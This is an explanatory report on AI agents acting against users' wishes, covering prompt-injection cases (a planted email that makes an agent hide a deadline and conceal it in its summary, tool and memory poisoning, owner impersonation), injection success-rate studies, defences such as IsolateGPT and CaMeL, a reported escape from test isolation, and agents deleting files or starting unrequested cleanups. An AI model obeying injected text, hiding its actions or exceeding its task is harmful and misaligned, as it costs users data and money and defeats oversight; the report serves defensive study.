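# Mismatch between AI agents' actions and their users' expectations as a security and privacy problem

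## How an agent acts for a user, and where a mismatch can enter

An AI agent is a program that carries out a user's request by taking actions itself. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software connects the model to tools such as a flight search, a payment service, an email account or a folder of files. With these tools, an agent can answer a question about flights, as a chatbot can, and also buy the ticket with the user's card and in the user's name.

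Software that acts on commands is older than language models. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and most commercial assistants of that kind match a command to a template that a developer wrote in advance, then follow its fixed steps (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *Personal LLM Agents*). The method is reliable, but the assistant can't do a new task until a developer writes a template for it. A language model removes that limit because it can put together a sequence of steps that nobody programmed. The supply of tools has also grown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

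An agent that chooses its own steps as it works can take steps the user never wanted. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, raise the general concern that an agent's actions may not match the user's intentions or expectations. Such a mismatch can cost money, destroy work or disclose private data to strangers, even with no intruder in the system.

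### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user types a request for a flight from Chicago to Boston on 12 March, for no more than $250. The agent's software includes this request in a longer text, the prompt, which it sends to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: general instructions, a definition of each tool the model may call, the limits on file and network access, any standing instructions from the user, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and finally the request. Most of these items have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that marks how much weight the model should give them. A booking agent needs different contents in its prompt but much the same arrangement.

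The model responds to the prompt with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for one concrete operation with its parameters. For the flight, the model first determines that it needs a travel reservation tool and the passenger's name and date of birth. Its first tool call might be a flight search with the parameters Chicago, Boston and 12 March. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the search, appends the list of flights to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user with a closing message.

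On a later pass, the agent retrieves the passenger's details from memory. A stored airline profile in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, can contain the user's name, home address, email, date of birth, credit cards and travel certificates, membership level, past reservations, and the name and birth date of a companion. The Boston booking needs only a few of these. The agent then shows the user the flight and fare and waits for a reply. Under the airline rules in the test's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before making any change to the booking database. When the user agrees, the model calls the booking tool, the tool returns a confirmation number, and the agent reports that the seat is booked.

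Companies have completed such purchases outside the laboratory. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* (The Paypers, 2026) describes one in which the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation, and Booked AI's agent then paid and obtained the ticket. The agent used a token in place of the card number, which it never saw. Mastercard's system, which was separate from the model, linked the payment to what the customer had approved and would have stopped it if the two had differed. The article quotes only executives of the firms involved, and one successful booking gives no error rate.

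Each part of the system that feeds the model text or data is a module. In the Boston example the modules would be these:

| Module | What it supplies | Who determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the agent's job and its fixed rules, such as asking before it pays | the agent's developer |
| Tool descriptions | what the search and booking tools do, and which data each one needs | the tools' developers, often outside firms |
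| Memory | name, date of birth, payment methods, earlier conversations | the agent, from past sessions |
| Tool results | flights, fares, the confirmation number | airlines and booking services |
| Files and web pages | a calendar entry, baggage rules | anyone able to send or publish them |
| Other agents | a proposal from a helper that only searches fares, if the system uses one | whoever runs that agent |

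By the time the agent makes the payment, the user has written perhaps two sentences of the prompt. The modules supplied the rest, and the model processes it all as a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data as a fundamental vulnerability.

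### What the user wanted, supposed and allowed

The Boston booking matched the user's intent, expectation and authorization, but an agent's action often matches only some of these. *Intent* is what the user wanted done when making the request, here to fly to Boston on 12 March. *Expectation* is what the user assumed the agent would and would not do to carry out the request, including unstated limits. *Authorization* is what the user has permitted the agent to do, which may be much less than the software lets it do.

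*Last to board* (2026), an article in The Business Times, gives an example of a failure of intent. Its reporter asked Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel site Ixigo, for help attending the first two days of a trade fair in Mumbai. Tara offered flights that left a week before the fair. Ixigo's co-founder Rajnish Kumar conceded that the assistant should have found out the dates, but the company had restricted which sources it could consult. Tara left the choice of flight and the payment to the reporter, so nothing was lost. If the reporter had skimmed the screen and bought the ticket, they would have approved a purchase that defeated the purpose of the trip.

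An agent can act in ways a user didn't expect even when it delivers the result the user wanted. Wu and colleagues point out that some users would rather type in their departure city than have the agent infer it from the phone's GPS sensor. An agent that reads the sensor may find the right flight at the right price, and the user may approve it without ever expecting the booking to involve reading the phone's location.

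Suppose the user approves a fare of $230 and the fare rises to $245 before the payment goes through. An agent that pays anyway serves the user's intent and stays below the request's $250 limit, but the user never approved $245. Whether the payment was authorized depends on whether the limit or the approval counts as the permission. The Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by agents, puts these in separate signed records. An "Intent Mandate" holds the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is away, and a "Cart Mandate" holds the user's final approval of exact items. Despite its name, the Intent Mandate is also an authorization. It records limits and may not include the user's reasons for travelling.

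### Why a wrong action is a security matter

*The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Afar, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that confuses the airport codes LAN and LAX and buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan, instead of Los Angeles. A chatbot can make the same mistake, but the user can read its wrong answer and ignore it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which produce text for a person to review, from agents, whose actions may be irreversible.

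The purchase succeeds because the agent has the user's access, and the airline's computer accepts the order because the login and card are valid. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may make it. An agent can pass the first check with a genuine token while lacking authority for the request. When a person buys a ticket on an airline's site, the same person wants the ticket and places the order. With an agent, the user asks, the model picks the action, other software holds the credentials, and a remote service receives the order. Security engineers have long called the danger in this arrangement the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with real authority uses it for a purpose that the requester had no right to pursue.

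Computer security has three classic aims, and an agent with valid credentials can defeat any of them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates them for agents. *Confidentiality* means that information reaches only those entitled to it, and an agent breaches it by giving a passport number to a shop that has no right to it. *Integrity* means that data and actions stay free of unauthorized change, and an agent breaches it by making an unwanted purchase or overwriting a file. *Availability* means that systems remain usable, and an agent can undermine it by running in an endless loop and using up paid services.

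Some chat programs can also leak private data through an action, because they automatically load images or links that appear in an answer. The address of an image can contain private data, which the program sends to the server's owner when it loads the image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which an invisible image sent the user's conversations to an attacker. The text alone would not have leaked anything if the software had not made the network request.

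Researchers disagree about whether a model's own errors are a security problem. Li and colleagues (2024) classified attacks under integrity and the model's errors under a separate heading, reliability. Kim and colleagues (2026) count hallucinations (content that the model makes up) among the threats to integrity, because an agent acts on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines violations by a written policy, so a prohibited action is a violation if it runs, whether it resulted from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective. This seems the most workable of the three positions, since the damage to the user's account is the same in each case. But a policy stops only what someone thought to prohibit, so the GPS reading is not a violation unless the user, or somebody on the user's behalf, has made a rule against it. The paper also concedes that enforcing a policy does not show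 that the policy captures what users meant.

Businesses have begun to treat an agent's access to its user's account as a hazard in itself. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines blocked third-party agents from booking its flights. *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Islands, 2026) quotes the airline's warning that actions by such tools "may result in unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles." JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from acting in customer accounts a month earlier, according to *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* (PYMNTS, 2026). United's statement does not document any losses of the kind it warns about, and the airline also has a commercial motive. The president of its rival JetBlue said that airlines partly fear agents will one day demand payment for bookings, and United's chief executive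 confirmed this.

The more access an agent has, the more harm a wrong action can do. The traditional rule is *least privilege*: a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Agents tend to break this rule. Wu and colleagues explain that a model can't use a tool or a piece of data it doesn't know about, so developers often give the agent unrestrained access from the start, including access the request doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, the site where programmers store code. With one common type of access token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach, though a request to correct a typo in one file needs almost none of this access.

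Wide access would matter less if models reliably chose the tool with the least access needed for the job. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, although one with less access would have sufficed. The test did not measure harm, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on the model to limit its own access. They also cannot easily set the right permissions in advance. A phone app does a known set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent gets its task from the user as a sentence, and the access it needs may become clear only halfway through.

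### Three causes, and what one assumes about each part

Wu and colleagues give three reasons why an agent's action may depart from the user's wishes: untrustworthy modules may influence the model, the model may make its own mistakes, or the user may disagree with the agent's course of action.

Their examples fit the Boston flight. A travel tool may instruct the agent to include the user's passport number, which a domestic flight does not require. The tool's maker might be dishonest, an attacker might have taken over the tool, or the tool might have a bug, but the model receives the same instruction in all three cases. In a second example, the tool is legitimate but its description calls for "relevant" user data. The model interprets the word more broadly than the developer intended, so the agent sends too much. The GPS reading belongs to the third cause, where every component works as designed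 but the user still objects.

These causes cannot always be distinguished by their effects. If an agent sends a passport number to a travel company, the record of the tool call looks the same whether a hostile tool requested the number, the model misread a form, or the number was necessary and this user would have preferred to cancel the trip. The first case calls for distrust of the tool, the second for a check on the model's reasoning, and the third for knowledge of the user. Some cases also do not fit clearly into this list. An agent that pays $245 when the user approved $230 has followed no hostile instruction, and the payment could be called either an error or an action the user rejects. Exceeding authorization to complete a task is known as overreach and needs separate treatment.

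Wu and colleagues base the three causes on explicit assumptions about whom to trust. They assume that outside tools may be dishonest, malicious or compromised, and that an attacker wants to use them to steal data from the agent's memory or from other tools. They assume that the model is prone to error but not malicious. They trust the surrounding software that reads memory, starts the model and makes network requests, in the sense that it is not malicious, though an attack may still deceive the agent as a whole. They also assume that users may withhold data even when the task cannot proceed without it.

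The assumption about the model is open to dispute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not assume that the model will behave well. It treats the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, as a possible attacker of the software that confines it. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues' milder assumption is probably adequate for everyday bookings, and it keeps attention on ordinary errors. In practice, the two approaches also share a design choice. Wu and colleagues place their permission software outside the model and give the model no direct access to it, so a model that behaved worse than they assume would still not grant its own permissions.

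Much writing on AI safety uses "misalignment" for a model that pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people who built or use it. Wu and colleagues, like She and colleagues, use it more narrowly for a mismatch between what an agent does and what its user wanted, and this report uses the narrower sense from here on. In this sense, an action can be misaligned even if the model has no goals. For example, a thoroughly obedient model can produce a misaligned action by following an instruction that came from a web page. A model with hidden goals might still spend years booking flights exactly as its users wish.

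## Untrustworthy modules that steer the model

A model's tendency to follow instructions becomes a weakness when strangers can write part of its prompt. In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Sending the user an email may be enough, and the attacker needs no password or access to the user's computer.

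### One stream of text

The cause is that the model receives its whole prompt as a single stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate its own instructions from data from outsiders.

Databases had this problem long before agents did. Attackers typed database commands into the name field of a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers now send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database treats whatever is in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to keep instructions separate from data.

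The role labels described earlier (system, developer, user, assistant) only partly fill the gap. The software attaches them, but they become part of the same stream, and the model gives them weight only because its developers trained it to. That training can fail when text inside a web page imitates a system message or the model's own reasoning. The software also cannot delete every instruction it finds in outside data, because users often want the agent to act on such text, as when an airline's page tells passengers to check in by a certain hour or a colleague's email asks for a file by Friday. The wording of an instruction does not show whether this particular user wants the agent to act on it.

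For these reasons, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, calls prompt injection a structural feature of agents built on language models rather than a fixable bug.

### From an email to a missed deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model calls the mail tool, which returns the recent messages. One concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instructions to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The software appends all the messages to the prompt and queries the model again.

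The model should now write its summary. If the injection works, the model first issues a tool call that marks a message as read, with the deadline email's ID as the parameter. The mail service accepts the call because an assistant that sorts mail has permission to do this. The model then neatly summarizes the other messages, and the user misses the deadline.

The false summary is part of the attack because most users read only an agent's final reply, and the full record of its tool calls is usually too long to inspect. An attack that leaves no trace in the reply can therefore go unnoticed until the damage shows up elsewhere.

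Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, blame such failures on permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. They propose that a system should allow an action only if

(T_B × T_I) / R_P ≥ θ

where T_B is trust in the information behind the action, T_I is trust in the plan, R_P is how destructive the action could be, and θ is a safety margin, typically above 1. Reading a stranger's email would lower T_B, so the agent might need the user's confirmation for something it could have done alone a minute earlier. The difficulty is in the numerator. Whoever assigns a number to T_B must already have judged how suspicious the email is, and the model has just failed at exactly that judgment.

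### Tools, web pages and files

A tool's developer has more ways to steer an agent than the sender of an email the agent reads. The tool's description is usually in the prompt before the agent acts, so a malicious description can redirect a task even if the agent never calls the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. A malicious tool can also return instructions with its results, and an update can make a tool malicious after months of safe use.

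A tool that isn't malicious can cause a similar mismatch. In the example from Wu and colleagues, a travel tool's description calls for "relevant" data, which leads the model to send too much, and some developers request more than the task needs because they want the data. A filter that looks for attacks will pass both descriptions, since neither contains an attack. A limit on the data each tool may receive, whatever its description requests, would help.

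The main difficulty with web pages and files is that many people can write to them. Dziemian and colleagues put their test injections in places that an outsider could plausibly control: review and message fields, code comments, descriptions of proposed code changes, and advertisements beside a web page. The owner of a site or codebase may be entirely honest, but an agent that trusts it also reads what other people have written there, such as guests' comments on a hotel's website.

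### Memory, other agents and people who are not the owner

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a Discord chat server and the ability to run commands. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them, and the paper presents eleven case studies of failures.

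Every agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions, but the agents carried out most requests from other people as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Two agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said that time was short, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine other emails.

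The wording of a request made a large difference. One agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, with the number, a bank account and medical details. Other failures damaged the system. A non-owner persuaded an agent named Ash to erase a secret by wiping its own email setup, which cut Ash off from its mail and left the secret on the provider's server. In another test, about ten large attachments made the email server unusable.

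Agents also misidentified the people they were talking to. A researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. At the researcher's request, it deleted its memory and configuration files and granted the researcher administrative access. Ordinary software could have compared the user ID with the owner's before the message reached the model, so this failure is easier to fix on a single platform than an instruction hidden in an email, though a dependable identifier may not exist across many platforms.

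An attacker can use an agent's stored memory to influence it again later. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on an outside website, where the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher then added clauses instructing Ash to remove people from the server and to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the clauses after each refusal and eventually got Ash to comply in every case.

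Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. An attacker's instructions can therefore reach a system the attacker has never contacted, through a message from another agent. One agent used the same channel to warn another that a researcher's requests for files followed a suspicious pattern, and the second agent announced that it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting record of that decision in the second agent's memory.

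One agent refused instructions that a researcher had encoded, placed in an image or disguised as configuration commands. It also resisted more than 14 variations of fake authority tags. The agents were better at resisting messages that looked like attacks than polite requests that gave a plausible reason.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. The researchers kept trying until they found a failure, and several of them failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which says that the software isn't meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to the agent's channels. But the leak of 124 email records required no unusual permissions or technical skill. Any agent that can read its owner's email and reply to strangers has enough access for such a leak.

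### How often attacks succeed

The newest models resist known attacks far better than models from a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models in July, scores robustness from 0 to 1. Its "connectors" test uses known injections in tool results, and its search and function-calling test uses stronger versions of much the same attacks.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
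|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the last column gives the share of attacks resisted, about 58 in 100 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 and 9 in 100 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI already knew these attacks. A developer can train a model to resist known attacks, but real attackers adapt their methods. In CAISI's experiments, first published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of attempts. After a team developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. The model is now old, but testing only against known attacks still understates the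 risk.

A different benchmark reverses part of OpenAI's ranking, in which Terra scored better than Sol and Luna. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 per cent of cases against Sol, 30.4 per cent against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna, compared with 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5. They succeeded in 20.8 per cent of cases against GPT-5.5, which had a perfect 1.000 on connectors.

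Dziemian and colleagues report the results of a large public competition. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran it with several AI developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including the email case. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

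These rates are hard to apply to everyday use. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which few real attackers would. The organisers had also asked for the providers' extra filters to be switched off. But the rates include every trial run and clumsy first draft, so a finished attack succeeds much more often than the average. The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants.

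### Why a model that resists 99.5 per cent of attacks still falls

Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so even a failure rate of half a per cent meant about 60 failures. These covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the competition's main rounds.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.005, that chance is about 39 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 1,000. An attacker can make 1,000 attempts by email, and the user may lose the money if just one succeeds.

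Attempts are not independent, however. In the figures on Schneier's site, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. From this the formula predicts about 38 per cent success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0 per cent. The likely reason is that failures cluster, with nearly every attempt failing on some tasks while others are easy to attack. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. Average success rose from 57 to 80 per cent, whereas independence would imply near-certain success.

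Because successful attacks cluster, the average success rate understates the risk. An attacker can look for the weak spots and keep attacking them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had first broken, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT families, even though first-time success against these models was rare. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. A single template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

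Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and newer models continue to improve unevenly. In Gray Swan's latest comparison, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections in the company's own test, if *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays the figure correctly. The tests differ too much to rank models across them.

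Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports a success rate of 31.5 per cent for attacks on the browser agent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Even so, Willison advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He was writing about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but he did not think this guaranteed it would withstand a more skilled attacker.

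Training a model on more attacks doesn't automatically make it more resistant to them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks from two automated tools. Attacks then succeeded in up to 47.5 per cent of 40 difficult tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, compared with up to 27.5 per cent against the version trained on 4,282. The larger collection apparently consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A filter that discards every suspicious document also discards the data the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent behind such a filter finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks.

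### Keeping tools apart

Some injections will fool the model, so structural defences limit what it can do when that happens. *IsolateGPT* (2025), by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, does this by separating tools from one another, much as a phone stops one app from accessing another's data.

The user's request goes first to a central component, the hub, which selects the tools the task needs. For each tool, the hub starts a separate compartment with its own copy of the model, its own memory and only that tool's description. Text from the tool reaches only the model in that compartment. If one tool needs something from another, its compartment must send a structured request through the hub, which can ask the user for permission.

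Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two taxi services, and one service's description includes an instruction to overstate its rival's fare. In an ordinary agent, this instruction sits in the same prompt as the rival's prices and may change how the model reports them. If the agent isolates the services from each other, the model that handles the rival never receives the instruction.

In tests reported by its own developers, IsolateGPT lost no functionality, and running time rose by less than 30 per cent for three-quarters of the queries. Running time does not capture the extra work users do in responding to requests for permission.

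Isolation would not have prevented the missed contract deadline, because the attacker's email, the deadline email and the operation that marks messages as read all belong to one mail tool and so share a compartment. Isolation also doesn't stop a dishonest taxi service from lying about its own fare.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that deals with the email case more directly. CaMeL divides the work between two models and a conventional program.

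The first model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. It writes the whole plan as a short piece of code: fetch the recent emails, judge the urgency of each, print the urgent ones. The program runs this code line by line. When a step requires reading free text, such as judging an email, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed form. An instruction in the marketing email may fool this second model, but the instruction cannot add a tool call that marks a message as read, because the plan contains no such step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the email.

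An attacker can still manipulate the data that a fixed plan uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The agent correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address, and send the document. If an attacker can edit the notes, they can replace Bob's address with their own, and the agent will send them the document while still following the plan.

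CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the program checks these records against written security policies. A policy might allow the agent to email a document only to people who already have access to it. The altered address would fail this check, and the program would stop the call or ask the user.

The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. Agents using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, while agents without the defence completed 84 per cent. That drop of seven percentage points is small for the protection gained, at least where an error would do serious damage. However, the proof covers only what the policies prohibit, and someone has to write those policies.

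Some of the loss is inherent in the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the accountant's email requests, the steps cannot be planned in advance because they are in the email. The agent must either refuse or bring back the original problem by letting outside text choose its actions.

False data is even harder to defend against. In the Boston booking, a good plan would search for flights on 12 March, discard those above $250, choose the cheapest and show it to the user before paying. Suppose one listing gives a fare of $140 but omits a compulsory $150 fee charged at the airport. The listing contains no instruction, the plan runs as written, and the passenger's details go only to the airline, as the policy requires. The user approves $140 but pays $290. CaMeL's records would correctly show that the price came from the listing, but they can't show whether it is true. Checking a second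 source might expose the fee, but the plan would have to include that step before the agent had seen anything suspicious.

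## Errors the model makes without an attacker

An agent can pay the wrong person even when none of the tools it uses or the emails and web pages it reads are malicious. The model may misunderstand the request, make up a missing detail or make a wrong assumption about the computer it is working on.

### Three levels of error

She et al. classify these errors by which part of the tool call is wrong. In their first example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls a tool named money_transfer and sends him $30, leaving the user with $60 less than expected. This is a *tool-level* error because the tool does not do what the task requires.

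In a *parameter-level* error, the agent picks the right tool but gives it the wrong values. An agent that did request money from Daniel would make this error if it asked for $300 or chose a different Daniel from the user's contacts. She and colleagues also count values that have no basis in the request or in anything the agent has read. By that standard, a guessed account number is an error even if it is correct.

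Their example of an *interpretation-level* error is a user who tells the agent to "handle" a payment request and says nothing more. The user might want the agent to pay it, reject it, report it or ask what to do. The agent pays it. The tool and the amount may be right, but the user never chose that option. She and colleagues think the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do.

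Errors of interpretation are the hardest to catch because the action doesn't contradict the user's words. If a user tells an agent to request $30 and it pays $30 instead, anyone who compares the instruction with the payment will see the mistake. But if the user said only "handle this" and the agent made a payment, a reviewer has to think of what else the user could have meant. ProvenanceGuard, an automatic check that She and colleagues built, looks for each level of error separately.

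### Requests with more than one reading

The order to "handle" a payment is an *underspecified request*, meaning that more than one course of action fits it given the available context. She and her colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. If the agent's memory held a standing instruction to pay all parking fines under $50, "handle this" would be clear enough for a $40 fine. An unambiguous sentence can also be underspecified. "Send the report to Maria" has only one meaning in English, but if the user knows two Marias, the agent could send it to either one.

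The agent therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a request is complete. It has to look at the context, which sometimes fills the gap. The travel assistant Tara could have looked up the dates of the trade fair if its developer had allowed it to, but only the user knows which Maria should get the report.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much agents gain from asking the user questions. They took programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real software problems, and removed important details from the descriptions. Some agents had only the incomplete description, while others could also question a second model, which played the user and had the full text. Being able to ask improved performance by up to 74 per cent. But the models were poor at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, so they often missed the need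 to ask. The simulated user also had every answer ready and never lost patience, which probably makes questions look more useful than they would be with real people.

*TAI3* (2025), by Feng, Xu and colleagues, presents a program that tests agents with requests based on a tool's parameters. It groups the requests by whether they supply a valid value, supply an invalid one or leave the value out. An agent should carry out the first kind, reject the second and ask about the third. The program then rewords a request, without changing what the user wants, until the agent gets it wrong. Across 80 tool functions, it exposed errors more efficiently than simpler methods did. Because the program searches for failures, its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users meet them. The results show, however, that an agent can handle a request properly in one wording and fail when the same request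 is worded differently.

An agent that asked about every gap would be tiresome, and for small matters a guess is better. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs c, then the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the probability p that the model guesses correctly is 0.9. If a wrong guess about a document's font costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, the expected loss from guessing is 5 cents, which is too little to justify interrupting the user with a question. If the model is guessing which account should receive $2,000 in rent, the expected loss is up to $200, and almost any question is worth asking. But this comparison depends on a good estimate of p, and a model that doesn't notice a gap in the request will put p close to 1. For expensive or irreversible actions, a developer would do better to require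 the model to ask than to let it decide based on its own confidence.

### Wrong beliefs about the computer

Some tool calls exactly match the request but still do damage because the model is wrong about what a folder, database or code branch contains. Programming agents are the clearest examples, since they can delete thousands of files with one command.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last one had to clear out an old test copy, which contained 614 Windows "junctions". A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes,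 when it should have deleted only about 7,300 of them.

The developer's wishes were clear, and the agent had the right tool and was clearing the right folder. A check that compared the tool call with the request would probably have approved the call, because the danger could be detected only by inspecting the disk.

One or two characters in a command caused other deletions. On Macs and Linux machines, `~` is shorthand for the user's home directory, which normally holds their documents, photos and settings. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or using the Trash. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code was deleting three project folders and added `~/` to the end of the list, a parameter-level error. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another case, in which the agent had earlier created a folder named `~`. When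 the agent tried to remove this folder, the command line replaced the symbol with the location of the real home directory before the deletion began. The model had identified the unwanted folder correctly but was wrong about how the computer would interpret its name. Docker sells software that isolates programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

An agent's error can be harder to spot when it is in a script the agent wrote. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* describes a developer whose online storage had filled up with files his application no longer used. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a script to compare the stored files with the references in a database and delete the rest. Only 34 kilobytes of the 3 terabytes remained, though the developer got his data back. Such a script deletes any file missing from its list of references, so if the list is incomplete,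 it can delete files that are still needed.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

In July 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.6, several developers reported that its largest model, Sol, had destroyed their data while working in Codex. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to an `rm -rf` command. The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when the agent ran tests that cleared its tables. Joey Kudish, who had backups, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested, during which a helper agent deleted files from his home directory because of a wrong or incomplete path.

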